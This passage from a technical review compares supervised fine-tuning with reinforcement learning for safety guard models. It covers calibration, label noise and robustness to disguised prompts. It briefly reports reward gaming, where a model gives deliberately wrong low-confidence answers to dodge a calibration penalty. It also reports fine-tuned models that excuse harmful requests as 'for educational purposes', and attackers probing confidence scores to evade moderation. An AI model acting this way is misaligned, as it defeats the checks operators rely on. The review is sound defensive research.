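Zhu and Kang directly tested how human labeling mistakes affect training. They took 600 examples from a dataset for training models to turn ordinary questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them. Across five models, training with GRPO on the original examples gave 5.7–12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. For a small training set, checking every label may help more than collecting more labels.

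Mathematical corrections don't seem to be a substitute for correcting the labels. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) proposes adjusting the rewards to compensate for known error rates, and tests this by flipping each answer's reward at random. A wrong label instead affects every rollout for that example in the same way. Zhu and Kang tried a related correction on the database queries, and the models still did 5.1–16.3% worse than those trained on corrected examples.

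Mistakes in rationales may matter less if reinforcement learning follows SFT. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) deliberately added errors to the worked solutions used to train a model on school mathematics problems. As they added more errors, accuracy after SFT alone fell from 43.61% to 13.80%. GRPO then raised it to about 60%, roughly the level it reached after SFT on correct solutions. A developer with a limited budget might therefore spend more on checking verdicts than on improving rationales. This advice is less certain for moderation, where a model with poor reasoning can still earn the reward half the time by guessing.

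### When reviewers disagree

The automatic check in RLVR can confirm that a verdict matches the label, but not that the label is right. Unlike a mathematical answer, which can be proved correct, a safety label records how one or more people interpreted a policy.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions from disagreement inherent in the task. If the buy-and-sell group's moderators can't agree about a dog's leftover tablets, they can add veterinary medicines to the rule. But careful reviewers who understand a hate-speech policy may still disagree about whether a joke is hateful, and more training or another round of review won't necessarily settle it.

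Suppose 60% of reviewers would call a joke hateful, and each label comes from one reviewer chosen at random. If RL gives a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, a model that always answers "hateful" averages 0.6, while one that answers "hateful" 60% of the time averages only 0.52. RL therefore encourages the model to always side with the majority. Label-only SFT has the lowest average loss when the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.6, which matches the split among reviewers. SFT loses that advantage if the developer keeps only the majority label, because both methods then train the model to treat the joke as a clear case.

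In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict how annotators' opinions would divide on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They compared DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models with ordinary chat models built from the same base models. On examples where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models predicted better in only 18% of comparisons. Reasoning was probably not the cause, because asking the ordinary models to think step by step usually improved their predictions. The results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, since the smaller DeepSeek models learned to reason through SFT on the largest model's outputs.

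With a different reward, reinforcement learning can learn from cases where reviewers disagree. Some of the labels in *LightDecision-1* gave a probability for each answer instead of naming one as correct. The paper reports its highest accuracy from using mostly single-answer labels for SFT and mostly probability labels for reinforcement learning. A developer who keeps every reviewer's vote could create such labels for moderation, but would have to pay several people to review each post.

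## Whether the model's confidence can be trusted

A platform can tolerate some wrong verdicts if it can tell which ones are likely to be wrong. The buy-and-sell group could remove a post automatically when the model gives "unsafe" a probability above 0.95, leave it up when that probability is below 0.2, and ask a moderator about everything in between. Antunes and colleagues similarly design their court-document models to send doubtful decisions to a person. They think a model that can decline to decide is more useful than one that is slightly more accurate on average.

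Sending only low-confidence posts to a moderator fails if the model is overconfident. A harmful post that the model labels safe with a confidence of 0.99 never reaches the moderator.

### Measuring calibration

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

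ECE = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the group's moderator checks 100 of the model's verdicts:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee useful scores. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every verdict a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of zero, but a moderator can't use its scores to decide which posts to check. ECE also falls when an overconfident model becomes more accurate. If a model gives every verdict a confidence of 1, its ECE equals its error rate, so halving the errors halves the ECE without making the scores more informative.

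### Why the usual reward favours certainty

Take a model that outputs only a verdict and gives the correct one a probability of p. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is p. SFT raises log p instead. The two gradients are:

SFT: ∇ log p

Reinforcement learning: ∇p = p × ∇ log p

On average, a reinforcement learning update points in the same direction as an SFT update but is only p times as large, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled answer. On a single labelled example, both methods push p towards 1, and neither has an advantage in calibration. They differ when similar cases have different labels, as with a joke that divided reviewers.

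Suppose 70% of annotators would call a post about a dog's leftover tablets "unsafe", and each label comes from one annotator chosen at random. If p is now the probability that the model gives to "unsafe", the averages are:

SFT loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

Expected reward = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

| Probability of "unsafe" | SFT loss (lower is better) | Expected reward (higher is better) |
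|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.70 |

The SFT loss is lowest when p, the model's probability of "unsafe", is 0.7, while the expected reward keeps rising until p = 1. The average SFT update to the model's raw score for "unsafe" is 0.7 − p, which is zero at p = 0.7 and negative above it. The average reinforcement-learning update is 0.4p(1 − p), which stays positive until p reaches 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of this update but not its sign.

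The same arithmetic applies when the annotators agree but the model can't tell 100 posts apart, 70 of which break the rule. Models are more often unsure for this reason than because annotators disagree.

SFT's advantage has limits too. The loss is lowest at 0.7 only on average over the training data. A model trained for many passes over a small dataset can memorise the labels and become certain of them all. The loss also doesn't guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar text.

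*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general proof about models that write out their reasoning. It shows that a model can earn the highest expected reward by putting all of its probability on a single correct output, and concludes that overconfidence is built into this kind of training. The proof doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a model that spreads its probability over many correct outputs earns just as much. The 70% example supports it better, because any doubt about the verdict in that example lowers the expected reward.

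### Calibration on moderation data

Yaldiz and colleagues measured ECE for the Qwen3 models they had trained on the same 500 moderation prompts with SFT or GRPO. The last row for each test gives the GRPO models' error rates for comparison:

| Test | | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | ECE before training | 16.17% | 24.29% | 17.33% |
| | ECE after SFT | 3.52% | 5.26% | 3.91% |
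| | ECE after GRPO | 12.20% | 11.00% | 10.68% |
| | Error rate after GRPO | 12.20% | 11.02% | 11.19% |
| XSTest | ECE before training | 22.97% | 18.18% | 15.45% |
| | ECE after SFT | 11.93% | 8.26% | 6.84% |
| | ECE after GRPO | 20.22% | 12.21% | 13.54% |
| | Error rate after GRPO | 20.22% | 12.22% | 13.78% |

SFT was better calibrated than GRPO in all six comparisons. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher on XSTest than on the other test set, more than three times as high for the smallest model and more than one and a half times as high for the other two. This fits the warning about unfamiliar text, but SFT's ECE on XSTest was still well below GRPO's.

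The GRPO models' ECE is almost the same as their error rate, which is what would happen if they gave nearly every verdict a confidence of 1. They had lower ECE than the untrained models because they made fewer mistakes. Yaldiz and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the distribution of the scores, which looked nearly identical before and after GRPO.

The smallest GRPO model misjudged about 144 of OpenAI's roughly 1,180 test prompts, and a moderator who reviewed only low-confidence verdicts would have seen hardly any of these errors. The SFT version of that model made more errors, about 192, but its confidence varied much more widely, so a confidence threshold might have caught some of them.

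The pattern was similar on commonsense questions, and one result shows how misleading a low ECE can be. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the largest GRPO model had an ECE of 4.88%, close to the SFT model's 4.29%. The GRPO model was right 94% of the time, so even near-total certainty produced only a small gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

### Where the certainty comes from

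Yaldiz and colleagues first asked whether GRPO could have learned better calibration from the models' own outputs. They sampled 64 answers to each moderation training prompt from the untrained models. Confidence exceeded 0.99 in 99.8% of answers from the smallest model, 94.6% from the middle one and 97.2% from the largest. Since GRPO can only reinforce what a model already produces, they argue that it had no calibrated answers to reinforce.

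A more basic obstacle to calibration is that the reward does not depend on confidence. A correct verdict receives a reward of 1 whether its confidence is 0.7 or 0.99, so GRPO would not have favoured calibrated answers even if the models had produced many of them.

The researchers then tested why the verdict token is so confident. If a model reasoned that the amoxicillin post gives away a prescription drug and answered "unsafe" with a confidence close to 1, they would replace that reasoning with reasoning from a prompt the model had judged safe, perhaps an advert for a bicycle, and have the model give its verdict again. If the verdict token reflected the model's assessment of the post itself, the mismatch between the post and the new reasoning should at least have lowered its confidence.

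The verdict flipped to match the borrowed reasoning in 100%, 92.4% and 96.9% of cases for the three models, in order of size, and confidence in the new verdict was still extremely close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the verdict token only extracts the conclusion already in the reasoning. Its probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to "safe" or "unsafe", and has little to do with whether the reasoning is right.

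The same thing happens outside moderation. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a 1-or-0 reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. When they used the probability of the answer's words as the model's confidence, ECE was 36%. They too point out that the model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning.

### Reasoning or reinforcement learning?

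As with accuracy, the gap in calibration could come from reasoning or from the training method, because only the GRPO models reasoned before giving a verdict. Yaldiz and colleagues did not train a model with GRPO on bare verdicts, or one with SFT on written rationales, which would have separated the two effects.

Most of the overconfidence was there before GRPO began. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus ECE. On OpenAI's set, that gives between 98.4% and 99.1% before GRPO and between 99.5% and 100% afterwards, so GRPO could raise it only slightly. SFT, by contrast, removed the overconfidence, probably because it trained the verdict token directly on labels with no reasoning in between.

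SFT on rationales might not have removed the overconfidence. The rationale in such training data nearly always supports the verdict that follows, so the model lowers its loss by becoming certain of whatever verdict the rationale implies. On this argument, reasoning before the verdict is enough to make the model overconfident in its verdict token, whether it is trained with SFT or RL.

Reinforcement learning can still increase overconfidence when a model starts out less certain. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Ordinary ECE, averaged over five mathematics tests, fell from 31.1% to 24.8% as the model became more accurate. But a version of ECE that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 31.2% to 36.2%. These figures use the probabilities of the model's words, not a single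 verdict token, so they may not carry over to a guard model.

A model can also be overconfident without reinforcement learning or reasoning. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, including three versions of Llama Guard, on 12 sets of prompts and replies. These were fine-tuned language models that gave their verdicts without reasoning first. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on replies, from MD-Judge. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts.

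Calibration also varied with the source of the text. When Llama Guard 2 judged replies to jailbreak prompts (those written to get around a chatbot's safety training), its ECE was 5.8% on one chatbot's replies and 39.4% on another's.

On jailbreak prompts themselves, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Liu, Huang and colleagues present this as a warning about its reliability, but overconfidence can't explain most of the ECE. With that F1, at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21 points of the ECE must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. A moderator who reviews low-confidence verdicts would then check many correct ones, while confident mistakes still got through.

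In the 2026 results, Yaldiz and colleagues' SFT models had ECEs of 3.5% to 5.3% on OpenAI's moderation set, compared with 9.0% to 33.8% for the six older guards that judge prompts. But the newer models had trained on 500 prompts from the same set, with the same labelling rules, while the older guards had trained on other data with other definitions of harm. SFT seems to calibrate a model well on the kinds of cases it was trained on, so a company that downloads a fine-tuned guard should measure its calibration again on its own content.

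### Adjusting the scores after training

A developer can correct confidence scores without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen on labelled examples, which pulls overconfident probabilities back towards the middle. Liu, Huang and colleagues fitted the constant on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. The scaling usually reduced ECE a little on replies, lowering one model's average from 17.8% to 14.6%, but WildGuard's average on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%.

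Another method needs no labels. It gives the model a blank input, records how strongly the model leans towards "safe" or "unsafe", and corrects every later verdict for that bias. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by about 200. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on a set of harmful requests, where "unsafe" is the right answer, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's mixed set. The method lowered the average ECE on prompts for all five other guards, although mostly by small amounts.

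Yaldiz and colleagues applied similar corrections to their GRPO models. The more effective one, isotonic regression, uses labelled examples to learn a rising step function from the model's scores to its actual accuracy. Fitted on part of OpenAI's set, it reduced ECE on the rest to between 4.1% and 4.9%, about as low as SFT. This is an easy way to close the gap if only ECE matters, but the correction can't reverse the order of any two verdicts. When almost all the scores are close to 1, it can mostly replace 0.99 with a score around 0.88, which is closer to the model's actual accuracy but doesn't help a moderator find the mistakes.

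### Averaging and reflection at Meta

Liu and colleagues at Meta ran into the same problem. Their reasoning models scored nearly every post close to 0 or close to 1, which hurt recall at 90% precision (R@P90). If 100 posts tie for the highest score and 80 of them break the policy, no threshold can separate them. Flagging all 100 gives 80% precision, so the platform can't reach 90%, however good the verdicts are overall.

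The first remedy is to average the model's probabilities over several rationales, which captures the doubt that remains in the choice of rationale. After a single rationale, the model is usually almost certain of its verdict, but it may reach the opposite verdict on another attempt at the same post. If three rationales give "unsafe" a probability of 0.99 and a fourth gives it 0.01, the average is 0.745, which is a more reasonable estimate than any of the four. This average approximates the model's real probability of reaching that verdict, which is a sum over all possible rationales.

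On Task 2, the averaging raised R@P90 by between 0.03 and 0.05:

| Rationales sampled per post | Gain in R@P90 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.03 |
| 32 | 0.05 |

The baseline was a single rationale generated without randomness. Sampling one rationale at random gained 0.03, so averaging may account for only about 0.02. The dip at eight samples suggests that differences this small are partly noise. Generating four rationales also takes about four times as much computation as generating one.

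Reinforcement learning may also reduce the benefit of averaging over rationales. The expected reward is exactly this sum over rationales, so training pushes the sum towards 1. The Meta team found that reinforcement learning made the model's answers to the same post more consistent, and when every rationale leads to the same verdict, averaging them no longer shows when the model is uncertain.

The second remedy changed the output format. After reasoning, the model gives a first decision, answers several narrower questions, such as whether the content contains a URL, and then gives a last decision, whose probability serves as the score. The effect on Task 3 was large:

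| Scoring method | Area under the precision–recall curve | R@P90 |
|---|---|---|
| Without reflection | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| With reflection | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, improved less than R@P90. This suggests that many of the violations previously had tied or nearly tied scores, and that reflection spread those scores enough for a threshold to separate them.

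This fix is appealing because it needs only one answer per post, but it is harder to explain, since the last decision also comes after the model has stated a conclusion. The narrower answers may sometimes conflict with the first decision and leave the last one less certain. Liu and colleagues report the comparison for one task and don't give ECE for either remedy, so the results show better ranking more clearly than better calibration.

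### Training the verdict token separately

Yaldiz and colleagues' own fix is to change the training so that GRPO trains only the reasoning and a supervised loss trains the verdict token. The target is a probability of 1 for a correct verdict. If the verdict is wrong, the target is 0.5 each for "safe" and "unsafe", because pushing the probability of a wrong verdict below 0.5 would make the model contradict its own reasoning.

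| ECE | OpenAI, 1.7B | OpenAI, 4B | OpenAI, 8B | XSTest, 1.7B | XSTest, 4B | XSTest, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 12.20% | 11.00% | 10.68% | 20.22% | 12.21% | 13.54% |
| GRPO with new loss | 8.67% | 7.11% | 7.11% | 15.48% | 8.89% | 6.41% |
| GRPO with new loss, then isotonic regression | 3.36% | 2.80% | 3.78% | 7.24% | 3.90% | 3.52% |
| SFT | 3.52% | 5.26% | 3.91% | 11.93% | 8.26% | 6.84% |

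The new loss improved calibration in every case and kept accuracy about the same as with ordinary GRPO. It also produced more moderate scores, which helps isotonic regression. The new loss combined with isotonic regression had a lower ECE than SFT in all six columns, although SFT was not corrected with isotonic regression.

Used alone, the new loss still leaves the model overconfident, partly because of its targets. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on one kind of post. Its average target is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so even perfect training would leave it 15 points too confident. With two possible verdicts, the overconfidence left after perfect training is always half the error rate. The measured ECEs are all somewhat higher than that. For example, the largest model made mistakes on 11.3% of XSTest prompts, half of which is 5.65%, and had an ECE of 6.4%.

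### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach asks the model to write its confidence as a number and includes that number in the reward. Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR. The model reasons, answers, analyses how uncertain it is, and states a confidence q. The reward subtracts the squared error of q, known as the Brier score:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the post that 70% of annotators call unsafe, the expected rewards are:

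| Verdict and stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe", 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| "Unsafe", 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| "Safe", 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

The model does best by choosing the more likely verdict and stating its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that this holds in general.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, "unsafe" at 0.7 and "safe" at 0.3 would each score −0.21, so the reward would not favor the better verdict. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a worse possibility, in which a model learns to give wrong answers with low confidence to avoid the penalty for being uncertain. They prove that RLCR's reward rules this out if the squared error has a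 weight of at most 1.

Suppose a developer gives a weight of 3 to the penalty on the squared error of the model's confidence, and asks the model to choose one of 28 categories of harm. If the model's best guess has a 50% chance of being right and it reports that confidence, its expected reward is 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. It can earn 0 instead by naming an obviously wrong category and reporting a confidence of 0. A choice between "safe" and "unsafe" is harder to exploit, because a model that knows one verdict is wrong also knows the right one. The model could still earn 0 by giving a malformed answer with a confidence of 0, unless the reward penalises malformed answers separately.

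Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant documents removed so that the model had good reason to be unsure. They also tested how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much from analysing uncertainty:

| Training | Analyses uncertainty when tested | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-or-0 reward | No | 63.0% | 37% | 46% |
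| 1-or-0 reward | Yes | 62.3% | 34% | 39% |
| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 9% | 26% |
| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 3% | 21% |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. On HotpotQA, asking an ordinarily trained model to think about its uncertainty lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by only three points, while RLCR without the uncertainty analysis lowered it by 28. That version also used about half as many words as full RLCR. Calibration was much weaker on other datasets, where the ECE was 21%, which is still poor.

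The researchers also trained a second model to predict whether the first one's answer was right. Its ECE was 7% on HotpotQA and 24% elsewhere, fairly close to RLCR's. However, this approach required running two large models.

### Separating confidence from accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that using a single reward for both accuracy and calibration creates a conflict. They prove that when a model is overconfident, the update that raises accuracy partly works against the one that improves calibration. Their method, DCPO, therefore rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. The reasoning and answer get the usual reward of 1 or 0. The stated confidence is scored by its distance from a target, which is a weighted average of whether this answer was right (1 or 0) and the share of right answers in its group of rollouts. If six of eight rollouts are right and the weights are equal,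 the target is 0.875 for a correct rollout and 0.375 for a wrong one.

The group's share matters because DCPO uses the plain distance from the target rather than the squared distance. If the target were only the 1 or 0 for a single answer, the best confidence in the 70% case would again be 1. A target based on the whole group draws the confidence towards 0.7.

On five mathematics tests, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 12.8%, compared with 56.5% and 13.9% for RLCR. GRPO matched DCPO's accuracy when it didn't have to state a confidence, but was far more overconfident. DCPO did less well in a later paper, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same model with each method three times. DCPO's ECE on mathematics was 21.7%, slightly worse than GRPO's 19.9%. RLCR's was 15.9%, although it was again the least accurate of the three. The ranking of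 these methods evidently depends on details of the training.

Fan and colleagues think the weakness lies in asking for a number at all. Models that state their confidence tend to repeat a few favourite values, such as 0.9 and 0.95, so right and wrong answers end up with the same score. Their method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses the relative probability of the two as the score. This varies continuously, and training can adjust it directly to reduce the squared error, with no sampling. The table compares how many different thresholds each method's scores allow, and how accurate each model is on the half of the coding problems it is most confident about:

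| | Thresholds, mathematics | Thresholds, code | Accuracy on most confident half, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21 | 17 | 79.7% |
| RLCR | 15 | 12 | 80.9% |
| DCPO | 22 | 10 | 86.3% |
| CREDO | 372 | 932 | 88.5% |

A moderation platform needs enough distinct confidence scores to control how many posts it removes. If half of all posts share the top score, as half of DCPO's coding answers did, the platform can't use the scores to remove only the clearest 10%.

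RLCR, DCPO and CREDO were developed for question answering, mathematics and code, and their results may not transfer to safety policies, where the label itself can be disputed. Still, CREDO and the repair by Yaldiz and colleagues divide training in a similar way. They use reinforcement learning for the reasoning, because it has no known target, and a supervised loss for the confidence, since the label provides a target. Antunes and colleagues' argument for using known labels directly also supports this division.

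Yaldiz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can see well-calibrated confidence scores could use them to find prompts close to the model's decision boundary, where a small change in wording might change the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". They suggest hiding the scores from users and using them only inside the platform, to decide which cases need a closer look.

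## How well verdicts hold up against adversarial prompts and new kinds of harm

People reword harmful content to get it past moderators. Someone whose posts offering amoxicillin keep getting removed from the buy-and-sell group might stop naming the drug or present the offer as a joke. The group's model may also have to classify kinds of harm that were not in its training data, for example when the group adds a rule against selling live animals.

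Researchers test judgment models against adversarial prompts and new kinds of harm in three ways. They run the model on a fixed set of disguised harmful prompts, test it on harms or policies missing from its training data, or let an attacker see each verdict and rewrite the prompt until the model judges it safe. A model can do well on one test and badly on another.

Supporters of reinforcement learning expect it to help with all three, partly because of a well-known result from outside moderation.

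### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a Meta model that reads text and images on two tasks, then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right". The table gives the share of card games solved, or of navigation steps that were correct, under the changed rules:

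| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The reinforcement learning started from a model already partly trained with SFT, which Chu and colleagues found was necessary for a stable output format.

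A moderation model fine-tuned under one policy may keep applying it after the policy changes. Zheng and colleagues cite this paper when they argue that a guard model can learn to analyse unfamiliar cases instead of memorising examples of misuse.

Some of the collapse may be specific to these tasks. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% in navigation probably means the model kept answering "north" when only answers like "left" counted. A guard can't fail this way, because its verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe" under any policy. Training also used only one rule, so the model could do well without reading it. Alibaba's SFT data removed that shortcut by pairing the same text with rules that reversed its verdict. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the training data as an explanation, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap.

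Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, challenge the claim more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, written by a larger Qwen model and verified automatically. When they tested the model on other subjects, its score on coding problems dropped from 37.5% to 14.8% early in training, then climbed to 55.1% by the end. If they had stopped early, SFT on mathematics would have appeared to damage coding ability.

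Even a toy arithmetic game was enough for some transfer. Fine-tuning on long worked solutions to the game raised the coding score to 43.8%.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same starting model, problems, batch size and number of updates. The GRPO column gives the better of two versions with slightly different rewards:

| Test | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 95.1% | 86.6% |
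| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| Coding | 55.1% | 44.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 63.3% | 51.2% |
| Broad knowledge and reasoning | 74.4% | 70.9% |

SFT did better on all five, including the three outside mathematics, while results on general abilities such as following instructions were mixed. The researchers caution that this does not show SFT is better in general, because they did not match total computation, and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward and can stop exploring varied answers. SFT also trained on a larger model's solutions, while GRPO had only the model's own attempts. A guard developer with access to GPT-4o has a similar advantage, but a safety rationale is much harder to check than a mathematical answer.

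SFT generalised only under certain conditions. The smallest model (1.7B parameters) gained little or nothing from the same data. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered the 14B model's coding score to 20.4%. Together with the results from Chu and colleagues, this suggests that the training data and the length of training can matter as much as the choice between SFT and RL.

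After SFT on the long solutions, the 14B model complied with 53.7% of harmful requests, up from 20.0%. After SFT on the same solutions with the long reasoning removed, it complied with only 23.3%. The model's reasoning often justified a harmful answer with phrases like "for educational purposes". These models were answering requests, not judging them, but a guard that reasons the same way might excuse a disguised request.

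### Fixed sets of disguised prompts

The closest matched comparison for guards is again Alibaba's test of one fine-tuned model before and after GRPO. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports these F1 scores on attack benchmarks:

| Test and output order | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts, verdict first | 93.66 | 93.79 | +0.13 |
| Attack prompts, reasoning first | 92.47 | 94.09 | +1.62 |
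| Replies to attacks, verdict first | 83.79 | 83.86 | +0.07 |
| Replies to attacks, reasoning first | 82.10 | 83.55 | +1.45 |

GRPO helped when the model reasoned first and made almost no difference when it gave its verdict first, much as it did on ordinary prompts. An operator can choose either order, so comparing the best version of each model is more useful. In that comparison, GRPO added 0.43 points on prompts and 0.07 on replies. These gains are too small to show that reinforcement learning made the guard more robust, especially since only the GRPO version received extra training.

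The released model, trained with SFT alone on the full dataset, scored 97.6 on attack prompts, nearly four points above either version in the experiment. It scored lower on replies, at 82.3. Some of the attacks may have resembled its training data, because one of the benchmarks comes from S-Eval, whose data Alibaba also used as a basis for the training set.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that guards such as Llama Guard stopped as few as 12% of attacks when their training had not included that kind of attack. Llama Guard had been trained on plainly worded harmful prompts, while many attacks obscure the wording. AdaptiveGuard detects unfamiliar inputs and continues training on them. It reached full protection after a median of two updates, twice as fast as Llama Guard did with the same continued training. It also kept an F1 of 85% on its original data, compared with 80% for Llama Guard. Llama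 Guard also improved once it was trained on the new attacks, so its main problem was probably missing examples.

A supervised guard can therefore do very well on a fixed test set if its training data includes similar disguises. Islam and colleagues tested ARBITER, their guard that weighs a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt, on the WildJailbreak collection. The version trained on another dataset, WildGuardMix, caught 96.2% of the disguised harmful prompts and flagged 7.6% of the harmless ones. AprielGuard, an earlier guard, caught about as many harmful prompts but flagged 31% of the harmless ones. ARBITER had not trained on WildJailbreak, but the two datasets share several creators, so their disguises may be alike.

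### Harms and policies absent from training

Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe, their guard trained by reinforcement learning without SFT, on WildGuardTest. None of RSafe's training data came from this set, which contains both plain and disguised prompts and uses its own categories of harm. They ran RSafe once with its usual list of harms and once with the test's own list in the prompt. These are the F1 scores:

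| Guard | Disguised prompts | Plain prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.069 | 0.163 | 0.120 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.314 | 0.595 | 0.482 |
| Llama Guard | 0.609 | 0.872 | 0.772 |
| RSafe | 0.668 | 0.845 | 0.772 |
| RSafe with the test's policy | 0.717 | 0.899 | 0.823 |

With its usual policy, RSafe beat Llama Guard on disguised prompts, did worse on plain ones and tied with it overall. Using the test's policy instead raised RSafe's score by about 0.05 on both kinds of prompt. The similar gains suggest that many of RSafe's errors came from applying a different definition of harm from the test's. If disguises had been the main obstacle, the change of policy should have helped more with the plain prompts.

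The experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because the researchers didn't test an SFT version of RSafe. They also left out WildGuard and GuardReasoner, two stronger guards whose training data was related to the test.

Islam and colleagues help fill this gap with results on the test portion of WildGuardMix. Two guards that appear in both papers scored almost the same in each (12.0 and 12.1 for OpenAI's moderation tool, 77.2 and 76.8 for Llama Guard), so the test sets are probably the same. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on a different dataset, AEGIS 2.0, using ordinary SFT without reasoning, scored 82.8. ARBITER, trained on the same data, scored 84.2. Both scores are higher than RSafe's, which was 77.2 without the test's policy and 82.3 with it.

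RSafe started from a different model and learned from different data, so these scores aren't enough to determine which method generalises better. But a guard trained without any reinforcement learning did at least as well as RSafe on this unfamiliar test.

Islam and colleagues trained three versions of ARBITER, each on one dataset, and tested each version on the other two. The table compares their F1 scores with the best rival trained on the same data:

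| Trained on | Tested on | ARBITER | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | 84.23 | 83.40 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | ToxicChat | 71.81 | 69.98 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS 2.0 | 81.85 | 83.80 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 67.98 | 61.67 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS 2.0 | 78.86 | 78.55 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 73.39 | 67.52 |

ARBITER performed best in five of the six settings, although its lead of 0.31 on AEGIS 2.0 is smaller than the variation between its own training runs. The models it was compared with were also trained with supervision, so the result shows that some forms of SFT generalise better than others, but not that SFT beats reinforcement learning.

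Scores vary widely between forms of SFT. Averaged over the six settings, the same Llama model scored 67.3 with simple reasoning and the ordinary loss, 75.3 with no reasoning, and 76.8 with ARBITER's two-sided reasoning and reweighted loss. That 9.5-point range is larger than the gain most guards get from adding reinforcement learning. An experiment that compares GRPO with only one form of SFT could easily exaggerate GRPO's advantage on new data.

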